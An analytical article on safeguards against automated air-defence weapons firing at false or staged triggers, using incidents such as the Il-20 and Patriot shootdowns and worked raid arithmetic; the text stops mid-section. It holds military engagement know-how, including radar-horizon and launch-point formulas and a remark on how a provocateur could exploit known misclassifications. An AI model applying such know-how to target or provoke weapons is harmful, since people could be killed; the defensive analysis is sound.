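# Safeguards against provoked automated weapon engagements

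## What a provoked engagement is and where safeguards can act

An automated weapon uses software for some or all of the work of finding a target and firing on it. Air and missile defences depend on such software more than most weapons do, because an incoming missile may leave a crew very little time to respond. A radar fault, a friendly aircraft on an unlucky course or a deception by a third party can resemble an attack closely enough that the weapon fires. An engagement is one decision to fire on one target, together with the firing that follows. It is provoked when the event that triggered it was not the attack it seemed to be, whether somebody staged that event or it happened by accident. Safeguards include second sensors, delays, geographic limits and human confirmation, but nearly all of them weaken the defence in some way when the attack is real.

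It can be hard to say afterwards what set a weapon off, as when Syria shot down a Russian aircraft in 2018. On the evening of 17 September, Israeli F-16 fighters struck a facility in Latakia, on the Syrian coast. Israel said that weapons-making equipment was about to be sent from there to the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Syrian air defences responded, and one of their missiles hit an Ilyushin-20, a reconnaissance aircraft belonging to Syria's ally Russia. The aircraft was 22 miles out to sea and returning to base, according to MPR News' *Russia blames Israel for shooting down of plane off Syria* (2018), and all 15 people on board died. The missile came from an S-200, according to CSIS's *Syrian Air Defenses Shoot Down Russian Aircraft*. People, not an automated system, fired it, but software in the same position would have had the same confusing information.

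Russia's defence ministry blamed Israel. Its spokesman said the Israeli pilots had used the Il-20 as a shield, and that Israel had warned Russia only a minute before the strike, although the two air forces kept a hotline for this purpose. *Russia blames Israel 'entirely' for plane shot down over Syria* (Linn, Shoval and Kahana, 2018) reports that the ministry released radar data and a fuller account five days later. According to this account, the Israeli warning referred only vaguely to industrial sites in northern Syria, so Russian commanders ordered the Il-20 home, and this brought it under Syrian fire. The Israeli jets jammed the radars and drew back after the first Syrian shots, and one of them then approached the coast near the Il-20, which was preparing to land. The Syrians could easily have mistaken the Russian aircraft for part of a second attack.

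Israel answered that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the Syrians launched, that the Il-20 had not been in the area during the strike, and that it had given much more than a minute's warning. An Israeli official told Linn and colleagues that the Syrians had fired more than 20 missiles. The War Zone's *Russia's Claim That Israeli F-16s Used Their Doomed Il-20 ... Doesn't Add Up* gives reasons to believe the Israeli side. Without Russian help the pilots could hardly have coordinated their movements with the Il-20, and with stand-off weapons they had no need to linger. There was also a precedent in April 2018, when, by the US account, Syrian batteries launched some 40 unguided missiles, most of them after an American, British and French strike had ended. The War Zone article predates the release of Moscow's radar data, and no neutral inquiry supports either version. Still,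 DW's *Putin* (2018) reports that President Putin himself spoke on the first day of a chain of "tragic accidental circumstances".

### Malfunction, misidentification and provocation

Israel described a misidentification made worse by careless fire. Russia alleged something closer to deliberate provocation, though its officials' accounts differed slightly. The ministry's spokesman said the Israelis had pushed the aircraft into the line of fire. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said they had hidden behind it because they expected the Syrians not to shoot in that direction. On his account, the Israelis used the Il-20 as cover and miscalculated how the Syrians would respond.

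Malfunction is the remaining cause, and the clearest example comes from Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who led the Army's study of how Patriot crews came to make such errors, reports in *Patriot Wars* that an interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter there and destroyed it. Earlier in the campaign, a Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado after the system misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that war, and these two hit friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

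In practice, the causes overlap. The British defence ministry suspected that a power failure had disabled the Tornado's identification transponder, which answers a friendly radar with a code (FlightGlobal, 2004). If so, a fault in the aircraft contributed to a misidentification on the ground. In 2007 Hawley still listed the F/A-18 as a misclassified aircraft, while the later account describes a false track that matched no real object. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) avoids having to sort the causes by grouping malfunction, human error and incomplete control over forces as accidental escalation. That suits a theory of how wars spread, but a designer needs the finer division because the remedies differ. Malfunction calls for better equipment, misidentification for better information, and provocation for a safeguard that still works after an opponent has studied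 it.

A real attack nearby makes misidentification more likely, as it did off Latakia. In December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan after trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Putin told Azerbaijan's president that Russian air defences had been repelling Ukrainian drones around the city at the time. He apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, and the United States cited early indications that someone had shot the aircraft (Fortune, 2024). A safeguard that relaxes once an attack is certain would be weakest in these conditions.

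### Catalytic provocation

Long before weapons could fire on their own, nuclear strategists used the term "catalytic war" for deliberate provocation by an outsider. The American strategist Herman Kahn (1960) defined it as a war between two major powers that a third party deliberately starts for its own reasons. The third party might be ambitious and hope to rise in the ranking of nations after the top two destroyed each other. Kahn thought it much more likely that the third party would be desperate, losing a war that only a great power's entry could reverse. He still ranked catalytic war as roughly the least likely of five ways a war could begin, because the instigator would run enormous risks and the superpowers would probably adopt "slow reacting systems with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war.

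Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that catalytic nuclear war has become more plausible. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, he describes an outsider who deceives two nuclear rivals at once, so that each believes the other has struck it. Most of his scenarios involve cyber operations and false information aimed at governments. He grants that no catalytic nuclear war has happened.

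Automated weapons affect one part of Kahn's argument, the stops. In automatic mode, a weapon selects and fires on targets unless a person intervenes, so one of those stops has become optional. A third party that would once have had to mislead a government for hours may now need to mislead only one battery's classification software for less than a minute. But it also gains less, because at this level a catalytic provocation, an act by a third party meant to make two others fight each other, produces a single engagement, and a war needs more than that. Schelling (1960) made this point about accidents in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, arguing that they can trigger decisions but that decisions cause war. After the Il-20 was shot down, for example, Moscow still had to choose its response.

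That reassurance holds only while people still decide how to respond. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a fictional story in which states program their red lines into drone fleets. Each automatic counterattack crosses another red line and sets off the next, a sequence that other writers call a flash war. The story doesn't show how likely such a war is, but it identifies the dangerous combination of automatic interception (destroying the incoming missile, rocket or drone) and automatic counterstrike (firing on the place or force from which the attack seems to have come).

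### The engagement chain and the modes of control

An automated engagement has six steps. A sensor detects an object. Software joins successive detections into a track with a speed and a heading. The system then identifies what the object is and whose it is. A person or the system decides whether the object is a valid target and whether to fire. The weapon fires, and the interceptor flies toward the target. Finally, the system uses its sensors to check whether the target is gone, and either ends the engagement or fires again.

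Modes of control differ in how much of the engagement people carry out. In manual mode, a crew interprets the radar picture, picks the target and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the software tracks and classifies targets and supports the engagement, but an operator must authorise any launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Horowitz and colleagues call this supervised autonomy and distinguish it from full autonomy, in which nobody watches the system for a time. US rules on autonomous weapons also address such supervision, but Hawley complains that a long-standing requirement for "positive human control" has never been clearly defined and can amount to someone merely being present at the console.

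Patriot has both semi-automatic and automatic modes. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down ballistic missiles at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly fighters, where mistakes in tracking and identification are much easier to make. The software was brittle in Hawley's sense, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and in automatic mode it gave operators few chances to intervene. Switching to automatic mode formally changes only the decision step, but in effect it also removes the person who might have caught an error made two links earlier in the chain.

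The main safeguards attach to the chain as follows.

| Link | How a false trigger gets through | Safeguards that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Detect, track | Interference or a staged event creates a track with no attack behind it | Corroboration: a second source must agree before the weapon fires |
| Identify | A harmless or friendly object lands in a hostile class | Corroboration by a different kind of sensor; a hold-fire window, in which the weapon tracks but may not fire |
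| Decide | The rules allow fire on the strength of a wrong identification | Limits on which responses may be automatic; human confirmation; a geofence, a stored boundary the weapon may not fire across |
| Fire | The error comes to light with the munition already in the air | An abort command; self-deactivation, in which the munition goes dead when a part such as its battery runs out |
| Assess | One wrong shot leads to more, or to a counterstrike | A circuit breaker, which halts some kinds of automatic fire past set limits; an engagement recorder, a protected log of what the weapon sensed, decided and did |

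All safeguards that make the weapon wait before firing share the same time budget, the seconds between first detection and the last moment at which interception is possible. An abort command uses almost none of that time, but it only works if somebody notices the error while the munition is in flight.

The destruction of the F/A-18 also shows how a safeguard at the wrong link can fail. After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so that it could select a target but not fire. When the false missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The safeguard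 acted only at the fire link and left the earlier decision to engage automatic, so bringing the launchers to ready was enough to cause a shot.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners faced a version of this problem, which they called the always/never dilemma. As Feaver and Geers describe it in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, political leaders demanded that nuclear weapons always be available, even after a surprise attack, and never be used by accident or without authority. Many measures that served one demand put the other at risk. An automated defence must likewise always fire at a real attack and never at a false one.

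Setting a higher threshold for firing spares more innocent aircraft but lets more missiles through. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real attack, *M* the harm if a real attack gets through, and *F* the harm of shooting at something innocent. Assuming the interceptor works, firing is the better choice when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If destroying an airliner would be nine times as bad as letting the attack through, the weapon should fire only when *p* is above 90 per cent. If letting the attack through would be four times as bad as shooting at something innocent, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

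The US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, put them under very strict limits after the F/A-18 shootdown. It withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence and required its specific approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get that approval. The order "took Patriot out of the fight", in Hawley's words, and did no damage only because Iraq fired no more missiles.

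Some measures ease both demands at once, and they are worth looking for before changing the threshold. One is better information. The battery that shot the Tornado lacked the shared air picture, which would have shown that the aircraft was one of a pair and that the other had a working transponder. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, the crew would have been more likely to override the machine if they had known this. Another is reducing the damage an attack can do. Schelling argued that a nuclear force that can survive the first strike need not react to the first alarm. Hardening or dispersing what the defence protects similarly lowers *M* and makes waiting less dangerous, though it is expensive.

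Feaver and Geers find the case for delegating fire in advance much stronger for defensive weapons, because there is little time to fire them and a mistaken shot may do less harm than a mistaken attack on enemy soil. In the terms above, *F* is often small for an interceptor aimed at a rocket over open ground, but it was not small off Latakia, where a defensive missile killed 15 of an ally's servicemen.

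The analysis so far treats false triggers as random, like the flocks of geese that Cold War radar operators feared they might mistake for bombers. A provocateur can choose the trigger, so *p* in the formula depends partly on him. Suppose a battery's software misidentifies one in every thousand of the situations that ordinary air traffic presents. That hypothetical rate may be tolerable when errors arise by chance, and a test on ordinary traffic would give the battery a score of 99.9 per cent. But someone who has learned which situation causes the error needs to produce it only once. He can also choose when to produce it. Johnson expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst of each other and take less care to establish who was responsible, so the same false trigger does more damage when tensions are high.

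A provocateur must know the system well, get his timing right and stay hidden, since exposure could turn both victims against him. Kahn counted that risk as a reason for doubting catalytic war, and a good engagement recorder increases it. The known cases are mostly errors, since neither Patriot shootdown involved a provocateur and the Russian charge over the Il-20 is weak. The argument for guarding against deliberate provocation therefore rests more on incentives than on past incidents. The risk of provocation also affects how much a defender should publish. Feaver and Geers observe that revealing some of the rules for nuclear delegation helps deterrence, while revealing too much helps an enemy defeat the system. Similarly, a provocateur would learn what to imitate if a defender published an automated system's firing threshold.

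## Measuring the time available to defend

A safeguard that makes a weapon wait uses some of the time available to defend, so how much it weakens the defence depends on how many seconds the defence had and what it would have done with them. For a target that flies straight at the defended site, the time available is the difference between the range at which the radar first detects the target and the shortest range at which an interceptor can still stop it, divided by the target's speed. The detection range is usually the hardest of these values to determine. For low-flying targets, the curvature of the Earth limits how far away the radar can detect them.

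### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar on the ground cannot see a missile that is still below its horizon. The greatest range at which it can see one is

*d* = 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *d* is in kilometres, *h*₁ is the height of the radar antenna in metres and *h*₂ is the height of the target in metres. An antenna at height *h* has its horizon at a distance of √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, and the target's own height adds a second term of the same form. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth as a third larger than it is. RF Essentials, a reference site for radio engineers, gives the formula with a radius of 6,371 km multiplied by 4/3, which produces the constant 4.12.

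A radar at a height of 15 metres can detect a missile flying at a height of 10 metres from about 29 km away. A missile flying at 250 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 116 seconds.

Because the heights enter as square roots, range increases more slowly than antenna height. Raising the antenna from 15 to 60 metres extends the horizon from 29 to 45 km and adds 64 seconds. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 400 km. In early March 2026 one such aircraft, an Australian E-7 Wedgetail, helped the United Arab Emirates (UAE) detect Iranian attacks, according to *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* (Fainberg and Fadlon, 2026). Early detection is one of the few measures that give a defender more time to check a target without letting more missiles through.

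The formula gives an upper limit, and the real range is often shorter because hills block the view or a small missile may return too weak an echo. According to RF Cafe, another engineering site, most aircraft radars lack the power to detect small objects at the ranges such formulas allow. Moist air just above the sea can also shift the point of first detection by several kilometres in either direction. A designer who needs a dependable estimate of the time available should take the detection range from trials in poor conditions and use the formula only to check that the result is possible.

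### Rockets, missiles and drones compared

The time available to defend varies widely by kind of attack. The rocket, cruise missile and drone in this table are invented cases with round numbers, but the ballistic missile times come from real weapons.

| Attack | Basis | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range rocket | Flies 10 km at an average of 400 m/s | 25 s in flight |
| Cruise missile | Seen at 30 km, flies at 250 m/s, interceptors work down to 2 km | 112 s budget |
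| Ballistic missile | Patriot crews' estimate at Al Udeid, 2025 | About 120 s budget |
| Ballistic missile | Iraq's Al Samoud | 180–240 s in flight |
| Ballistic missile | Iraq's Al Hussein | 360–420 s in flight |
| Slow drone | Seen at 20 km, flies at 50 m/s, interceptors work down to 2 km | 360 s budget |

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the flight times of the two Iraqi missiles. A ballistic missile climbs high enough for a radar to detect it from far away, so the horizon limits detection less. But the flight time is longer than the time available to defend, because a battery can engage the missile only near the end of its flight.

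The time available to defend can be much shorter than the warning time. In June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar that about 44 US soldiers had stayed behind to defend with two Patriot batteries. The soldiers had hours of general warning and had already pointed their launchers north, but they expected to have only about 120 seconds once the attack came, according to the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Caine (2025), in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*.

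Some of the available time passes before the first interceptor is launched. In 2004, Bertuccelli estimated that a Patriot crew needed 50 to 100 seconds before launch: 20 to detect the incoming missile's launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor. Newer equipment may be faster. By these estimates, a crew with 120 seconds could have as few as 20 left for the interceptor's flight, and a crew facing the rocket in the table would still be detecting its launch as the rocket neared the ground.

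### The example raid

A designer has to estimate how many more missiles a delay of a given number of seconds would let through. The following example works this out for an invented raid, with numbers simple enough to check by hand, and later sections use the same raid to measure the effects of other safeguards.

Sixteen cruise missiles fly together towards one defended site at 250 metres per second. The radar detects them at 30 km and interceptors can stop them down to 2 km, which gives a time budget of 112 seconds. The defence has four fire channels, so it can guide four interceptors at once. Each channel has a firing cycle of 20 seconds, the time needed to launch an interceptor, reach a target and check for a hit. Five cycles fit into 112 seconds, so the defence gets 20 shots. A sixth cycle would end at 120 seconds, when the missiles hit the site.

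Suppose a defender has 20 shots against 16 missiles, and each shot has a probability of 0.8 of destroying its target. The defender would score 16 hits on average, enough to destroy every missile, but each miss beyond the fourth lets a missile through (a leaker). The expected number of leakers is 0.7, and at least one missile gets through in 37 per cent of such raids.

A 20-second delay leaves 92 seconds, enough for four cycles and 16 shots. Each missile then receives one shot, a fifth of the shots miss, and 3.2 missiles get through on average. A 40-second delay leaves time for only 12 shots. The defence never fires at four of the missiles and misses an average of 2.4 of the others, so 6.4 get through on average.

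| Delay | Full cycles left | Shots | Expected leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 s | 5 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 13–32 s | 4 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 33–52 s | 3 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 53–72 s | 2 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 73–92 s | 1 | 4 | 12.8 |

The first 12 seconds of delay let no more missiles through, because five cycles take only 100 of the 112 seconds. The thirteenth second removes a whole cycle and lets 2.5 more missiles through on average, but the next 19 seconds have no further effect. If the crew in this example took Bertuccelli's 10 seconds to verify the target, the check would therefore let no more missiles through. If they took 60, they would have time for only two cycles, and 9.6 missiles would get through on average. A designer who knows which delays remove a cycle can sometimes fit a check into time that the defence would otherwise waste.

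The example assumes a constant firing cycle, but an interceptor takes longer to reach a missile 25 km away than one at 5 km, so in practice early cycles would be longer and late ones shorter. It also assumes that the missiles arrive together. An attacker who spaced them out would give the defence more time. Hits are assumed to be independent, which would be wrong if one fault made every interceptor miss. The example also assumes that the defence has interceptors to spare and fires none at decoys. The hit probability is an assumption too, and at 0.6 the expected number of leakers would be 4 even with no delay.

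The simplification that affects the baseline most is that the defence can reassign unneeded shots to surviving missiles, which requires it to see the result of each shot in time. If it had to assign all its shots in advance, with one for every missile and a second for four of them, the baseline would rise from 0.7 leakers to about 2.6. The calculation also slightly overstates the defence's performance when few missiles remain, because two interceptors may then be chasing the same missile, and one is wasted if both would have hit. Allowing for this raises the baseline from 0.7 to nearly 0.8.

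The raid in the example is at the threshold of a saturation attack, one with more missiles than the defence can engage in the time it has. Above that threshold, each lost cycle means four fewer shots and about 3.2 more missiles getting through. Well below it, the defence has shots to spare. If the raid had eight missiles instead of 16, a 40-second delay would let through only about 0.1 missiles on average. The same safeguard can therefore do almost no harm in one raid and be ruinous in another.

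More warning also lets the defence tolerate a longer delay. With the 60-metre antenna from the earlier calculation and interceptors that could reach targets at its full detection range, the time budget would be about 172 seconds. After a 40-second delay, the defence would still have six cycles, one more than the original defence had with no delay.

### The same arithmetic for slow drones

If the attackers are instead propeller-driven drones flying at 50 metres per second, and the same defence detects them at 20 km, the time budget is 360 seconds. That is enough for 18 cycles and 72 shots, or more than four shots at each of 16 drones. A 40-second delay removes eight shots, but the expected number of leakers stays close to zero.

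Against 60 drones, the 72 shots score 57.6 hits on average, and about three drones get through. After a 40-second delay, the defence has 64 shots and scores about 51 hits, so about nine get through. There is no spare time to absorb the delay, because 18 cycles fill the 360 seconds exactly. Slow targets do not always leave time to check, because the cheapest drones are also the ones an attacker can most easily send in large numbers.

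Jet engines remove much of the extra time. At an assumed 100 metres per second, the same 60 drones would leave the defence 180 seconds, enough for 36 shots, and about 31 drones would get through even if no safeguard delayed a shot.

### Raids in Ukraine and the Gulf

Recent wars have produced raids far larger than either example, though attackers usually spread them over a whole country and many hours. In November 2026 Russia launched 6,421 long-range attack drones at Ukraine, with 707 in the largest night raid. Ukraine reported downing 5,284 of them, or 82 per cent, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that adds up both sides' daily reports. On that count, about 38 drones a day were not downed. The largest missile raid that month involved 84 missiles in one night. The newsletter's missile totals can't be used to calculate an interception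 rate, because they show more missiles destroyed than launched.

About 44 per cent of the Russian drones had jet engines. Ukraine downed 2,062 of these 2,809 jet drones, or 73 per cent, and 89 per cent of the others. The gap fits the arithmetic above, but the comparison is rough because the slower group includes some decoys and the two kinds may have flown against different targets. The gap also varied from night to night. On 7 November, when 137 of 172 drones had jet engines, Ukrainian defences neutralised 149, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026). Even if every drone that got through had a jet engine, the defences stopped 83 per cent of the jet drones that night.

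These percentages cannot serve as the hit probability in the example because Ukraine may fire several times at one drone, and its totals include drones that it disabled electronically without firing. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported that on 26 November Ukrainian forces shot down or suppressed 87 of 113 drones, while officials recorded hits at 20 locations.

Russia faces still larger numbers of drones, if its defence ministry is right. The ministry claimed 1,300 interceptions in a single attack in mid-November, according to Irish Examiner's *Russia says air defences intercepted 1,300 Ukrainian drones in aerial attack* (2026), and counted 1,441 the following night. Owl Insight judges the ministry's data almost certainly heavily manipulated. Ukraine does not publish how many drones it launches, so we can't calculate an interception rate from these figures either.

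The heaviest raid in the Gulf came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when the UAE detected 137 Iranian ballistic missiles and 209 drones. It reported destroying 132 of the missiles and intercepting 195 of the drones; the other five missiles fell into the sea (Aletihad, 2026). From the third day until mid-March, the attacks averaged 9.3 ballistic missiles a day and never exceeded 17, according to calculations from official UAE figures in *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026). A designer who sized a delay to the average day would have badly misjudged the conditions on the first day.

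Interception rates depend on how one counts missiles that fall into the sea. By 10 March the UAE had detected 262 ballistic missiles. According to the breakdown in Aletihad, 241 were destroyed, 19 fell into the sea and two fell on land. If the 19 count as failures, the rate is 92 per cent. If defenders let them go because they saw they would miss, the rate is above 99 per cent. Binnie gives 95 per cent and notes that the ministry then stopped publishing the breakdown and replaced the word "detected" with "engaged".

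The UAE reported intercepting 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles before the ceasefire of 8 April. Fainberg and Fadlon put the interception rates for drones and ballistic missiles consistently above 95 per cent, but say that censorship makes them hard to verify. The drone rate looks a little high, since the ministry reported intercepting 1,385 of 1,475 drones, or 94 per cent, up to 10 March. Fainberg and Fadlon also warn that Iran's cheap drones seemed designed to use up costly interceptors. The example raid does not account for interceptors running out.

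Small raids can get through too. On 1 April Qatar said it had intercepted two of three cruise missiles, and the third struck an oil tanker, according to Janes (2026).

In the example, 0.7 leakers out of 16 is an interception rate of 96 per cent. A 20-second delay lowers the rate to 80 per cent, and a 40-second delay lowers it to 60 per cent. The gap between the UAE's reported success and Ukraine's is about as large as the effect of losing one firing cycle in the example, although the real gap has many other causes.

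### What failing to fire has cost

The American frigate USS Stark had time to defend itself on 17 May 1987 but used no weapons or countermeasures. It was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War when an Iraqi Mirage fighter approached. A radar aircraft had reported the Mirage from about 200 nautical miles away, more than an hour before the attack. The Navy's formal investigation found that the fighter turned towards the ship at a distance of 30 miles (U.S. Navy, 2018). Less than five minutes later, two Exocet missiles hit the ship 30 seconds apart, killing 37 sailors.

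According to the U.S. Naval Institute's reconstruction, a radar operator asked at 21:03 to send the Mirage a standard warning, and the officer in charge of the ship's defence told him to wait. The aircraft turned in at 21:05. It fired its first missile at 21:07 from 22.5 nautical miles (42 km), and the missile hit at 21:09. At the Exocet's speed of about 600 miles an hour, the flight would have taken about 155 seconds. By the horizon formula, a radar 15 metres above the sea could have detected a missile flying at 10 metres for the last 108 seconds. But the captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had no warning until a lookout sighted the missile a few seconds before it hit.

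Fear of shooting at the wrong aircraft contributed to this. The ship carried a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can engage incoming missiles on its own. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept it out of automatic mode because it might fire on harmless low-flying aircraft. He also said someone was switching it to automatic when the first missile struck, but the investigation found it still in stand-by. An operator at another console had turned off the audible missile alarm, later explaining that it went off too easily.

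The crew's assumption was reasonable given the odds. Iraq was nearly an ally, and its air force had flown 330 such missions in nine months without attacking an American warship. In the notation of the previous section, *p* was low but *M* was very large. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, since the missiles may have come in along the edge of the area the Phalanx could cover. However, the crew could have made less risky preparations. Three days earlier, another Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer Coontz, whose crew asked the plane to identify itself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile onto its launcher and armed the decoy launchers. None of these steps required firing, and all of them shortened the time the ship would have needed to respond to an attack.

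On 28 January 2024, a slow drone struck Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan. An unknown object appeared on the base's radar at 5:31 a.m., and at 5:35 the drone exploded among the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. According to the Stars and Stripes (2025) account of the Army's investigation, the watch team was following an American drone as it landed. Team members later said they had noticed only two objects, which they took for birds or judged too distant to matter. The attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with the American drone's landing.

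Early reports described the error differently. West Hawaii Today's *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan* (2024) cited officials who linked the American drone's return to the failure to shoot, and listed Coyote interceptors among the base's defences. But the later investigation found that the base had only electronic counter-drone systems. Four months before the attack, the regional Army command had refused the base a system that could shoot drones down.

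Four minutes would have been enough time for a defence like the one in the example. A drone at 50 metres per second covers 12 km in that time, and the defence could complete ten firing cycles before the drone came within 2 km. Even without interceptors, the base could have used the time to shelter people, since a false alarm would have done little more than interrupt their sleep. The investigation faulted the watch team for never assessing the object, and nobody gave the order to take cover.

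In a similar attack on 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, a post that CBS News (2026) describes as thinly fortified. The soldiers reportedly got no warning to evacuate, and the military had denied requests for more protection, according to *Kelly, Warren, Blumenthal, and Gillibrand Investigate Hegseth's Failure to Protect Troops* (2026), a release from Senator Mark Kelly's office. The Army investigated the attack and told the families its initial findings, but in August Senator Baldwin's office (2026) was still asking in a letter for those findings to be released.

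Defenders in the same war also made the opposite mistake. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). In December an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats in the area.

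## Deciding which responses may fire automatically

Delay matters far more for some responses than for others. In the example raid, waiting 40 seconds before intercepting lets through an average of 6.4 missiles instead of 0.7, while a government loses almost nothing by waiting 40 seconds before retaliating. A designer should therefore decide separately for each response whether it may be automatic. With a single setting for the whole defence, automating the most urgent response would also automate the least urgent and most dangerous one.

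### The response ladder

The table below ranks six responses to an apparent attack from mildest to most severe. Each is judged by how soon it must happen to be useful, whom it harms if the trigger was false, and whether anyone can undo it.

| Response | Useful only if it happens | Harm from a false trigger | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within seconds | Lost sleep and work; crews who stop trusting the alarm | Yes |
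| Jam the attacker's radio or navigation signals | Before the drone or missile arrives | Friendly drones, aircraft and others who rely on the same signals | Mostly, by switching off |
| Intercept over one's own territory | Within the time budget, often under two minutes | Friendly or civilian aircraft; people under falling debris | Only by an abort in flight |
| Intercept beyond the border | Early in the same time budget | The same, but the victims may be another state's citizens | Only by an abort in flight |
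| Fire on the launch site | Within minutes, before the launcher leaves | Anyone near the site, including people who had no part in the attack | No |
| Retaliate more widely | Hours or days later, unless the attack would destroy the means to retaliate | Large numbers of people, and perhaps a war | No |

Alerts pass all three tests. At Tower 22, an automatic alarm would have given the soldiers up to four minutes to take cover. But false alarms can still cause harm. On the Stark, an operator had silenced the missile alarm because it went off too easily.

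Jamming is nearly as easy to justify. It can bring down a friendly drone or disturb an airliner's navigation, but the interference ends when the operator switches the transmitter off.

Interception over a state's own territory can kill people, as the two Patriot shootdowns did, so automating it needs a stronger reason. The short deadline is that reason, because a person who takes two minutes to decide may be too late to intercept. Interception beyond the border has the same deadline, and starting earlier can allow the defence more shots. But a mistake there may kill another state's citizens in that state's airspace, and its government may mistake the shot for an attack. Automatic fire across a border therefore needs limits on where the weapon may fire.

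A strike on the launch site or a wider retaliation does the most harm if triggered falsely and allows the most time to decide. Neither can stop a missile already in flight. In the example raid, destroying every launcher just after it fired would leave all 16 missiles on course. The rule is therefore to allow automatic interception, within limits, and to require a person's agreement for any counterstrike.

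### One track, two points

A single radar track can yield both the point where a rocket will land and the point it came from, so the same data could set off either response. For an unpowered rocket over flat ground, ignoring air resistance, the time at which it is at ground level is

*t* = (*v* ± √(*v*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

where *h* is its height when the radar measures it, *v* is the speed at which it is climbing and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The plus sign gives the time until impact. The minus sign gives a negative number, the time since launch. Multiplying each by the horizontal speed gives the distance to the two points.

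The short-range rocket from the previous section flies 10 km at 400 metres per second. Ten seconds after launch, it is about 736 metres up and climbing at 24.5 metres per second. The formula gives +15 and −10 seconds, so the rocket will land 6 km ahead of its current position and was launched 4 km behind it.

The calculated launch point can be as accurate as the predicted impact point. If the radar misjudges the climbing speed by 2 metres per second, the predicted impact point moves by about 100 metres and the calculated launch point by about 65. Real rockets complicate the calculation because they accelerate while the motor burns and air resistance slows them afterwards, but a good radar with a good model of the rocket can still locate the launcher accurately enough to shell it.

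The two points differ in how much else must be true before it is right to fire. Interception is justified if the object is real, dangerous and going to land on something worth protecting. The defender need not know who fired it or why. If a third party fires a rocket at a town hoping that someone else will be blamed, shooting it down is still right.

A counterstrike also requires that the launcher still be there and that the people around it belong to the attacker. If the strike is meant to punish or deter a government, that government must have ordered the attack or at least allowed it. Radar measures none of this. Suppose a defender is 95 per cent sure that a track is a real rocket and, if it is, 80 per cent sure that the army controlling the launch area fired it. The chance that the army deserves a counterstrike is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent. A third party can lower the second figure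 without interfering with the radar, by firing from the area that army controls.

The calculation also works only for objects that follow a ballistic path. Cruise missiles and drones can turn, so their last heading may not point back to the launcher, and a ground radar may first detect them hundreds of kilometres from where they started. Their impact point is also less certain. An aircraft flying towards a town will usually pass over it, so automatic interception of anything that flies like an aircraft needs better identification than automatic interception of rockets.

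Israel's Iron Dome, a defence against short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and fires only at those heading for places it protects. In March 2018 it launched interceptors although nobody had fired a rocket. The Israeli army said afterwards that machine-gun fire from Gaza had set it off. The launch wasted the interceptors and alarmed people living nearby, but the interceptors struck nobody.

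If the same false detections had controlled an automatic counterstrike, shells would have landed in Gaza, near the machine guns or wherever the software placed the imaginary launcher. People there might have died, and the armed groups would have had a reason to fire real rockets in response. False interceptions can also do harm if an aircraft is in the way, as happened in 2003 when a false ballistic missile track led a Patriot interceptor to the American F/A-18.

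### Launchers that move and interceptors that run out

One objection to this split is that it lets launchers escape. A mobile launcher can fire and drive off within minutes. If a person takes five minutes to approve a counterstrike, the shells may land on an empty field, and the launcher can fire again from somewhere else.

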